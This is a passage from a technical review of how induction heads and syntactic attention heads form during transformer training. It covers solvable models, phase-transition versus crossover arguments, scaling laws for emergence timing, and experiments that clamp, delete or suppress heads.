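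Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived equivalent numbers from the training process. Their simplified two-layer transformer has 28D² weights, where D is the number of dimensions of each item, or 114,688 weights when D = 64. They proved that if all the weights start at zero and every update uses the average gradient over all possible data, the weights move along only 19 fixed directions, whatever D is. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items leaves the task unchanged, so the average gradient can't be biased towards any direction among them.

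In their experiments, three of the 19 numbers grew much larger than the rest:

- a, how strongly each label attends to the item before it
- b, how strongly the final item attends to the label whose item matches it
- c, how strongly the network outputs what the second head copied

When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the induction head formed in nearly the same way, slightly sooner.

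They also proved when each number first reaches ½ in an idealized version of this three-number model. With n item–label pairs in the context, c reaches ½ first, after a time proportional to n, followed by b and then a, both after times proportional to n². With ten times as many pairs, b and a therefore take about 100 times as long. The training signal for c is weak because an untrained second head averages over the whole context, and the right label makes up only about 1/n of that average. The signal for b is weaker still, about 1/n², because the untrained first head also passes on only a small fraction of the matching item. Once b and c are in place, a receives a strong signal and rises quickly.

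This theorem establishes when the induction head forms, but not how suddenly. Lavie and colleagues point out that even exact timescales of this kind can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, because either can have them.

### Why a product of small quantities produces a plateau

In both models, the right label gets through only if every part of the circuit works, so the network's success behaves roughly like a product. As a simpler example, suppose a network outputs the product of three weights a, b and c, the correct output is 1, and training reduces the loss ½(1 − abc)² in very small steps. Then a changes at the rate

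da/dt = bc · (1 − abc),

and the equations for b and c have the same form. Each weight learns slowly while the other two are small. The table compares products of one, two and three weights that all start at 0.01.

| Weights multiplied | Time until product reaches 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise divided by time before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 23 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 98 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

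The rise takes about the same time in every row, but the delay gets much longer. With two weights, the product follows the logistic curve exactly. With three, each weight has grown from 0.01 to 0.1 by time 90, but the product is only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. The parity networks show the same kind of hidden progress.

Starting the three weights at 0.005 instead would double the delay and barely change the length of the rise. Training a real network from smaller initial weights is therefore one way to test this explanation. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the weights start at exactly zero, but untrained attention is uniform. The delay comes from the small share of the signal that uniform attention lets through, about 1/n.

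### Finding one informative token

Other solvable models put several heads in a single layer, so they can be used to study when heads specialize. Sagitova and colleagues use a task with one informative token in each sequence. Every token is a list of D random numbers. A hidden pattern is added to the token at one random position, and the network has to output that token.

Each head is "rank-one", meaning it has a single trainable vector. It scores each token by how well the token matches this vector, converts the scores to attention weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens. The network's output is the unweighted average of the heads' outputs.

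In the "flipping" version of the task, the hidden pattern has two features. One is the same in every sequence, while the other has a random sign. In one simulation, each feature shifts the informative token by 1.4 along its own direction, and the random noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 10,000 dimensions.

One head can learn the constant feature, but it can't use the flipping feature well, because a head tuned to the positive sign directs attention away from the correct token when the sign is negative. Two heads can use the flipping feature if one is tuned to each sign. In this task, specialization means that the heads separate along the flipping feature.

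The network learns the two features at different speeds. All the heads first move together towards the constant feature, which takes a time of about 1 in the simulation (time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate). Before the heads separate, the two signs of the flipping feature pull equally hard in opposite directions. Only tiny chance differences in the initial weights upset this balance, and they have to grow exponentially before the heads separate, at a time of about 10.

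In theory, the duration of the first phase does not depend on D, while that of the second is proportional to ln D. Sagitova and colleagues conjecture a dynamical phase transition in this second phase, with time divided by ln(√D/η), where η sets the size of the initial weights. Even at D = 10,000, the moment of separation varied between runs, and the theoretical curves matched the simulations only when the researchers started the curves from the measured initial values.

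With more features, the heads first learn the features that vary most. With two features and four heads, each head learns one of the four combinations of signs rather than a single feature. Some heads first move towards a combination that another head already has, then switch to a free one. A specialized head can therefore respond to several features at once, and its early direction may differ from its final one.

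### Three phases in the amount of data

Catteau and colleagues study the same task but leave out training time. They fix a dataset of N sequences and ask which weights minimize the training error plus a penalty of strength λ on large weights. (This λ is unrelated to the LLC.) The control parameter is N/D, the number of sequences per dimension, and N and D go to infinity together.

Two sets of order parameters describe the result:

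m(h, f) = (vector of head h) · (feature f) / D

q(h, h′) = (vector of head h) · (vector of head h′) / D

The first measures how well a head has aligned with a feature. The second compares heads with each other, and ½(q₁₁ + q₂₂ − 2q₁₂) is zero only if heads 1 and 2 are identical. With two heads, the flipping task has three phases.

| Phase | Alignment with constant feature | Alignment with flipping feature | Difference between heads |
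|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Equal and positive | Zero | Zero |
| Differentiated only | Equal and positive | Zero | Positive |
| Specialized | Equal and positive | Opposite and nonzero | Positive |

When the penalty is strong enough, the middle phase is absent. The heads stay identical until N/D reaches a critical value, then separate along the flipping feature in a second-order transition. Simulations with D = 2,000 and ten random seeds closely matched the theory.

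The middle phase appears when the penalty is weak. The vectors of the two heads can be written as u + v and u − v, where v is half the difference between them. In the specialized phase, v points partly along the flipping feature. In the middle phase, v points in directions that fit random quirks of the training set and are unrelated to either feature. The heads have different attention patterns in both phases, but the difference helps them find informative tokens in new sequences only in the specialized phase. Because they fit these quirks, the heads also need more data to learn the flipping feature than they would with a somewhat stronger penalty.

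Heads can therefore differentiate without specializing. A researcher who measured only how much the heads' attention patterns differed could observe a phase transition in the strict sense even if the heads learned nothing useful there. Comparing networks trained on separate datasets would help distinguish the two cases, because heads that fit quirks of their dataset should differ in unrelated ways across datasets, while heads that learn a feature should differ along the same direction each time.

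### A cascade from strong features to weak ones

Catteau and colleagues also study a version of the task with no constant feature. Each feature's weight varies randomly across sequences, with mean zero and a variance ν that measures the feature's strength. At first, more data increases the test error because the heads fit noise. As N/D increases further, the heads learn the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, each in its own second-order transition. Because the analysis describes the best weights for each dataset rather than the steps of a training run, this order depends only on the data and the loss.

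The thresholds for the heads have to be computed numerically, but Catteau and colleagues give a simple formula for the best possible learner, which needs less data than the heads do. It recovers nothing of a feature until N/D exceeds 1/ν². Beyond that, with x = N/D, the recovery on a scale from 0 to 1 is

(xν² − 1) / (ν(xν + 1)).

For features of strength 5 and 4, this gives:

| Sequences per dimension | Recovery, strength 5 | Recovery, strength 4 |
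|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

With 4,000 dimensions, the two thresholds are 160 and 250 sequences. A feature half as strong needs four times as much data. Each curve has a corner at its threshold, so these are phase transitions in the strict sense, but they are gradual. The data must increase more than tenfold for recovery of the stronger feature to rise from zero to 0.66.

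The cascade also appears outside the single-location task. Catteau and colleagues trained transformers on artificial sequences in which the next token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more important than others. Models trained on more data used more of the groups, starting with the most important.

### Linking the amount of data to training time

The same calculation explains both the critical amount of data and the time at which heads specialize during training. Suppose there is no constant feature, and let m be the heads' alignment with the strongest feature. While m is small, the quantity that training minimizes is approximately

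constant + ½ · (λ − C · N/D) · m²,

where C measures how steeply the average error falls away as m moves from zero. If N/D is below λ/C, the penalty wins, and m = 0 is the bottom of a valley. Above λ/C, it is the top of a hill, and the best weights lie elsewhere.

Now consider training without a penalty, on new sequences at every step. The alignment starts near η/√D and grows as e^(Cτ), where τ is the training time. It becomes noticeable when τ is about ln(√D/η)/C. This gives the relation

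(critical N/D) / λ = (specialization time) / ln(√D/η) = 1/C.

If C were 0.5, for example, a network with λ = 3 and D = 5,000 would need 6 sequences per dimension, or 30,000 in total. With η = 0.001, the training time would be about 22. Catteau and colleagues ran both kinds of simulation with these values of λ, D and η, and found that the heads specialized close to the predicted 1/C.

The relation covers only the first feature, and it is exact only in the limit of a strong penalty, a correspondingly large amount of data, infinitely many dimensions and vanishing initial weights. Catteau and colleagues expect the two sides of the relation to differ outside these limits, though the mechanism should be the same.

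They suggest that some sudden changes during training may reflect a phase transition in the amount of data. The relation supports this for their model, but the curve of alignment against data has a different shape from the curve of alignment against training time. Just past the critical amount of data, a settled network's alignment is still small, and it increases gradually with more data. During training, a small alignment grows exponentially, which looks like a jump. A steep training curve therefore doesn't show that the underlying transition is first-order.

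Training time and the amount of data also differ in how they depend on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach a given τ, so the network sees twice as many sequences before its heads specialize, although the critical dataset size doesn't change.

### A copy head that does appear in a jump

Lavie and colleagues study a single head that has to output, at every position, the token before it. The sequences are random, so the head can only succeed by learning to attend one place back, as the previous-token head in an induction circuit does. The order parameters are the strengths of two attention patterns, one spread evenly over the sequence and one entirely on the previous token. The control parameter is the number of training sequences.

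Lavie and colleagues compare softmax attention with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, on sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. With softmax, the head attends evenly until there are about 300 training sequences. Copying then becomes as favourable as even attention, and the best solution jumps from one to the other in a first-order transition. With linear attention, the head ignores the context at first, then starts to attend evenly in a second-order transition. (This happens at about 23 sequences according to the formula, but is given as about 100 in the description of the experiments.) From roughly 320 sequences, the head shifts gradually towards copying, in a crossover rather than a phase transition.

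Networks trained with a standard optimizer followed the predictions closely. Every run with softmax attention reached the best solution, but some runs with linear attention got stuck without reaching it. Lavie and colleagues report only the linear-attention runs that reached it.

They conclude that the type of attention determines the order of the transition. That may be true for their copying task, but Catteau and colleagues' model also uses softmax heads and has a second-order transition. Symmetry probably explains the difference. Two identical heads can separate in two mirror-image ways, because either head can take the positive sign, and the separation can start from zero in both directions. Linear attention has a similar symmetry, because reversing the signs of both the attention and the output weights leaves the output unchanged. A single softmax head lacks this symmetry because its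 attention can't be negative.

Lavie and colleagues argue that growing fluctuations precede a second-order transition but that a first-order transition gives no precursor signal, which makes the onset of copying intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because the networks that Rubin and colleagues studied showed growing fluctuations before a first-order transition. The theory itself also predicts the threshold for copying from sequence length, vocabulary size and regularization strength, so someone who understands the mechanism can predict the onset even if earlier scores show no sign of it.

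### Grammatical heads in BERT

To test whether real heads also depend on the amount of data in this way, Catteau and colleagues trained small BERT models, with four layers of eight heads, on datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Each sequence had 128 tokens from books or Wikipedia. They trained five models per dataset size for 10,000 steps each and evaluated each model at the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out text.

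Each model's score was how often its best head matched a word with its grammatical parent (such as a subject with its verb) in 1,000 newspaper sentences. Averaged over the five runs, this score rose sharply over a limited range of dataset sizes, and the error on held-out text changed abruptly at the same point.

Earlier work had seen such heads appear during training, and this experiment showed that they also need enough distinct data. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with 1,000 sequences went through their data about 2,560 times and those with 60,000 about 43 times. Training for longer didn't make up for too little data. In separate, longer runs, models with small datasets overfitted early and never showed the drop in error that accompanied grammatical heads in models with larger datasets. The heads also appeared at all four learning rates that Catteau and colleagues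 tried.

Catteau and colleagues regard the results as strong support for a phase transition in BERT, but the experiment can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover because it used only one model size. When they checked the four most common grammatical relations separately, they found that heads for all four appeared at the same dataset size. This fits the theory less well than their other results, because the solvable model predicts a cascade if the relations differ in strength. They interpret the result as a sign that the model acquires grammar in a coordinated way. The relations could also be about equally strong, or the dataset sizes, which are mostly 3,000 sequences apart, could be too widely spaced to reveal a cascade.

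The stopping rule also complicates the comparison between the theory and BERT. In the theory, an explicit penalty limits overfitting and training continues until the weights settle. In BERT, overfitting is limited mainly by stopping at the lowest held-out error, which Catteau and colleagues acknowledge makes the critical dataset size depend on the learning rate. They propose repeating the experiment with a penalty and training each model until it converges.

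### How far the models can be trusted

The second-order transition that Catteau and colleagues derive has not yet been rigorously proved. They use the replica method from statistical physics, which analyses several imaginary copies of the network that all learn from the same data. They assume replica symmetry, which means that any two copies resemble each other to the same degree. Mathematicians have proved that this assumption gives correct results for many problems whose loss has a single valley, but the loss here has several. If the good solutions fell into many unrelated groups, the assumption would fail and the predicted phases could be wrong.

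The agreement with simulations makes a serious error unlikely in the cases Catteau and colleagues tested, but they warn that the assumption needs the most scrutiny when the penalty is weak. The phase in which heads differ without learning a feature occurs there, so the evidence for it depends more on the simulations, which show it at D = 6,000.

Lavie and colleagues use different approximations. They assume strong regularization and a very wide network, and they describe every possible attention pattern as a mixture of two. Their experiments suggest that this loses little accuracy, except near the linear crossover, where randomly sampled networks briefly showed other patterns.

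All these models leave out much of what happens in a transformer. In the single-location task, the heads learn only where to attend, not what to copy, and no later layer processes their output. The tokens are random noise apart from the planted pattern, whereas words depend on each other in many ways. Training also provides the correct token directly, while a language model has to learn from predicting text that copying is useful.

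None of these models has both a full induction circuit and a derived phase transition. The models of Reddy and of Muşat and colleagues contain the circuit, but neither study derives a singularity. The models with a derived transition have only one attention layer, which is too few for the circuit. Lavie and colleagues propose studying a two-layer transformer next, partly to see whether the copy head's transition is of a different kind when an induction head depends on it.

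## Experiments that shift, slow or block the transition

Solvable models suggest that heads can form suddenly because several small quantities multiply together. To find out what happens in real transformers, researchers have changed the architecture, the data or the training loss and observed the effect on the heads.

If an intervention delays prefix matching, in-context learning and the bump in the loss by the same amount, the metrics alone can't have created the event, because its timing changed and they didn't. The change is then real but not necessarily sudden, since a gradual improvement measured on a steep metric would also be delayed. The slope of the curve is better evidence about suddenness. If an intervention can lengthen the rise in small increments, abruptness is a matter of degree. If it turns a sudden curve into a smooth one on the same metric, the suddenness came from whatever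 the intervention removed.

### A shortcut for the induction circuit

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues built "smeared key" models, in which induction heads don't need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Each head mixes the key at position j with the one before it:

new key at j = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

During training, the head learns a number s between 0 and 1. At s = 0, the key at "leys" in "The Dursleys" encodes the preceding token, "urs", which an induction head has to match.

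One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major causes of in-context learning, part of the two-layer models' improvement should have come early and the rest at the usual time, but Olsson and colleagues report no such split.

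The one-layer result also makes it less likely that induction heads and in-context learning merely share a cause, such as the model learning to use one layer's output in the next. A one-layer model can't do that, yet its in-context learning still improved. In larger models, other mechanisms that combine layers could also contribute, and the paper rates this experiment as weak evidence about larger models.

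*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a built-in copying head to language models. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in standard models, and the modified models copied better. Models apparently form fewer induction heads when another component does the copying. The comparison uses fully trained models, so it doesn't show how suddenly the remaining heads formed.

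### Deleting heads

Olsson and colleagues also deleted heads from small models at each checkpoint, making more than 50,000 deletions in all. In attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Deleting most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning, probably because damaging ordinary prediction leaves more room for context to improve predictions, which widens the gap between the losses on early and late tokens.

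The evidence is weaker for models that also have MLP layers, which process each position separately. The large models were not tested by deleting attention heads, because testing a model ten times the size would take about 21 times as much compute.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) deleted the strongest induction head in small open models and compared the effect with that of deleting 24 random heads. Deleting the induction head significantly impaired copying in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Deleting the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found that models without their token-copying heads paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Another set of heads, which copies whole words, still worked.

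As Barez and colleagues point out, deleting a head shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. It doesn't show that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop, so interventions during training matter more here.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on individual parts of the circuit. Their two-layer attention-only transformers were given two handwritten characters, each followed by a random label, and had to label a third character of the same class as one of the first two. Accuracy first stalled at 50%, as the networks picked at random between the two labels in the context. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

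Several heads did the same job. Deleting the strongest induction head left accuracy at about 98%, and so did deleting all the other heads in its layer instead. Deleting a single head can therefore make induction heads look less important than they are, which may partly explain the weak results in GPT-2.

The researchers then used a method they call clamping on a network with one active head in its second layer. Throughout training, they fixed the activations of one part of the circuit at the values it should eventually produce, so the network had to learn only the rest.

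| Parts fixed | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | First layer, matching, copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| First layer | Matching, copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer, matching | Small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |

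"First layer" here means attending to the previous token and passing on its information. "Matching" means comparing the current character with that information, and "copying" means outputting the label.

These results are the best evidence about what causes the sudden drop. Every row used the same metric, but the sudden drop disappeared when the network had only one part to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the interaction of three parts, each learned smoothly, may produce the apparent discontinuity. Such an interaction needs no threshold, so it can explain a sudden drop without a phase transition in the strict sense.

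A product of three small weights has the same kind of plateau, but it doesn't explain why fixing the first layer made the drop in the table much shorter. When all three weights start at 0.01, fixing one of them cuts the delay from 98 to 3.5 but barely changes the length of the rise. One possible reason for the shorter drop in the real network is that fixing the first layer also separated its output from other information in the vector, which may have made the remaining parts easier to learn.

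Clamping also helped explain why some data delay the transition. With more classes of characters, the network took longer to learn matching but not copying. With more labels, it took longer to learn copying but not matching. Either change delayed the sudden drop in the full network's loss.

### Predicting when induction heads form

Singh and colleagues used only 50 characters and five labels in most of their experiments. Aoyama and colleagues studied similar questions on ordinary web text. They trained 50-million-parameter, two-layer models on a billion tokens each, saved 30 checkpoints per model, and varied the batch size B from 4 to 512 and the context size C from 4 to 2,048. After adding larger GPT-2 models and six Pythia models, they had 35 models to which they fitted the law

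updates before induction heads emerge = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

For B = 16 and C = 1,024:

1. e^13.26 is about 574,000.
2. 16^0.37 is about 2.79, and 1,024^0.62 is about 73.5.
3. 574,000 / (2.79 · 73.5) is about 2,800 updates.
4. Each update uses 16 · 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads emerge after about 46 million tokens.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed to reach the transition by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces updates by 35% and increases tokens by 30%. Using more tokens per update therefore helps, but not in proportion to the extra data.

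For the six configurations they trained with three random seeds, Aoyama and colleagues list the results on what appears to be a base-10 logarithmic scale. Converted to updates, the results compare with the law as follows:

| Batch | Context | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 16% |
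| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 8% |

The timing varied little between seeds, but several of these differences are smaller than the gaps between checkpoints, so the true variation could be larger. The law's errors are larger than the differences between seeds. With a batch size of 16, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 should have saved 35% of the updates by the law's prediction, but it saved only 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the benefit of larger contexts levels off while the right token gets harder to find, so the law may not extend to much larger contexts.

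The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates the law's precision, because both counts include the factor B · C, which varies enormously between configurations. A better test is predicting updates in models left out of the fit, where the law explained 77% to 93% of the variance. The GPT-2 models also all had the same peak learning rate, so the constant may be different at other learning rates.

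Even so, these runs settle a doubt about the 2022 study, in which the learning rate was still rising during part of the phase change. Here the learning rate peaked after 10 million tokens, and induction heads emerged after at least 20 million in all six repeated configurations.

### Repeated pairs and the slope

In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, a larger batch shifted the onset without changing the slope of the rise per update. A larger context made the onset earlier and the rise steeper. Longer texts contain more repeated pairs of tokens, so the researchers tested repetition separately by keeping batch and context size fixed and varying the share of text chunks with at least one repeated pair.

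More repetition in the data made the rise steeper (a rank correlation of 0.93) but had no significant effect on when it began. When only 30% of chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads emerged. The effect on steepness suggests that abruptness is a matter of degree.

The slopes alone don't show that the rise took longer in models trained on less repetition, because those models also ended with lower scores, and a rise to half the height in the same time has half the slope. The correlation between repetition and onset was not significant, but at −0.64 it was fairly strong, and a few more configurations might have revealed a shift.

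### The training examples behind the jump

A sudden rise could also come from a sudden change in the data, such as a run of unusually repetitive text. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training examples that most affect a particular head. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measure of the head's function would change if one example counted slightly more in training.

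The examples with the most influence on induction heads were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. To test whether these examples mattered, the researchers retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out influential examples (at most 10% of the data) made the heads form later or more weakly, while duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had little effect.

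In-context learning rose and fell with the heads. This is good evidence that the two are connected, although repetitive text could also teach the model other ways to use context. The heads eventually reached similar scores in both kinds of run, so the examples affected how quickly the heads formed more than their final scores.

Induction scores jumped, but the influential examples were spread evenly over the stretch of training studied. Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400–1,500 with others from before or after that window, and the replacements worked too. Induction scores kept rising even when the researchers randomly masked 95% of the examples in the window so that the model learned nothing from the masked ones.

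These results rule out a burst of special data as the cause of the jump. The masking result is less surprising given the law from Aoyama and colleagues. Masking 95% of examples is roughly like using a batch one-twentieth the size. If the masking had been in place from the start of training, heads would need about three times as many updates under this law (20^0.37 ≈ 3), not twenty times as many.

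Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that learning accumulates steadily until the number of tokens reaches a critical threshold. The threshold can't be a fixed number of tokens, because the number needed changes with batch size. Steady accumulation is also compatible with smooth exponential growth, which has no threshold.

Developers normally shuffle training data, which spreads repetitive text evenly, so an even spread of influential examples doesn't show that the model is equally ready to learn from them at any time. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tested the effect of timing by giving induction examples extra weight during different periods of otherwise identical runs. Extra weight during a critical window made the heads form sooner, while extra weight too early delayed them or produced no stable heads. The effect of these examples apparently depends on when the model learns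 from them, and little on which period they come from.

*Patterning* reports that giving more weight to induction patterns produced earlier and stronger induction heads in a small language model, while suppressing those patterns prevented the induction circuit from forming. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed copying throughout training by counting towards the loss only tokens that induction couldn't predict correctly.

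### Suppressing syntactic heads

Other attention heads besides induction heads also seem to appear suddenly. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues trained BERT models and tracked heads that attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. These heads appeared in a brief window at the start of a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The changes remained abrupt when the researchers used continuous metrics, and when they plotted the changes against the size of the weights instead of training steps.

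To test whether the heads caused the improvement, they added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ suppresses syntactic heads and a negative one promotes them. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Model | Loss | Grammar score | General language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
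| Heads promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Heads suppressed | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Heads suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppression removed the clear onset of both syntactic heads and grammatical ability. The table helps rule out general damage as the explanation, because promoting the heads worsened the loss and the general score even more than suppression did but left the grammar score unchanged.

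But models can learn some grammar without the heads. The suppressed models still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that these models eventually learned other ways to represent some of the grammar. Across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, those with stronger syntactic attention were not significantly better at grammar.

Syntactic heads appeared sooner and more strongly after brief suppression. As the suppression was lengthened, they appeared later and their rise shrank until there was no clear rise. The size of the jump therefore varied gradually with the length of the suppression, as one would again expect if abruptness is a matter of degree. Brief suppression also improved overall performance, but this advantage disappeared with longer training.

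### Fit to human reading times

People generally take longer to read words to which a language model assigns low probability. As training proceeds, a model's probabilities first predict reading times better, then often worse, even though the model keeps improving at predicting text. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* links this turning point to the emergence of specialized heads, rather than to the count of around 2 billion training tokens that earlier researchers had identified. Aoyama and Wilcox varied the batch size so that the heads emerged at different token counts, and the turning point moved with them in three of four reading-time datasets.

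A turn from improvement to decline is useful evidence because stretching the vertical axis can't create or remove it. But one-layer models also began to decline, so the turn doesn't depend on induction heads in particular. Deleting individual heads didn't show which ones caused the decline either. None of the 200 correlations between a head's specialization and the effect of deleting it was significant after correction for multiple tests.

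Aoyama and Wilcox then penalized syntactic or copying attention throughout training. The penalties often reduced the decline in fit to reading times but rarely removed it, and penalizing syntactic attention reduced it more consistently than penalizing copying. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the transition changes what models learn afterwards, rather than creating particular heads that make them less humanlike. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalties merely made the models somewhat worse, since past the turning point worse language models tend to fit reading times better.

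### What remains open about a strict phase transition

These experiments show that metrics alone didn't create the event, and they make it unlikely that a change in the learning rate or a burst of unusual data caused it. They don't establish a phase transition in the strict sense, because most track scores over training time, which is not a control parameter, and none tests whether the change becomes singular as models grow.

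Aoyama and colleagues came closest to running a suitable experiment. They trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token reappears (frequency, F) and how often it is then followed by the same token as before (reliability, R), and measured the best prefix-matching score at the end of training. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens have appeared before, and two of those four have the same successor as the first time, so F is 0.4 and R is 0.5.

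They fitted the final score with an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = 4.30 · (0.47 ln F + 1.25 ln R + 2.32)

At a frequency of 0.5, this gives:

| Reliability | Fitted score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |

Aoyama and colleagues describe a decision boundary between text that produces induction heads and text that doesn't. The fitted boundary is fairly wide, since reliability has to more than double for the score to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But an S-curve is always smooth, so fitting one would hide a real jump or corner. All the models were the same size, so the result can't distinguish a rounded phase transition from a crossover. Repeating the experiment with wider models would show whether the boundary gets narrower. Training models from many seeds at a reliability of 0.2 would show whether scores cluster near 0 and 1, as they should if there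 are two stable states.

In the BERT experiment, every model had the same loss function once Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, but syntactic heads emerged clearly only in those that had been free of the penalty from early on. This dependence on history may be a sign of hysteresis, but it could also reflect very slow recovery, because the comparison came after 100,000 training steps, before the models had settled. A stricter test would raise and lower the penalty gradually and let the model settle at each value.
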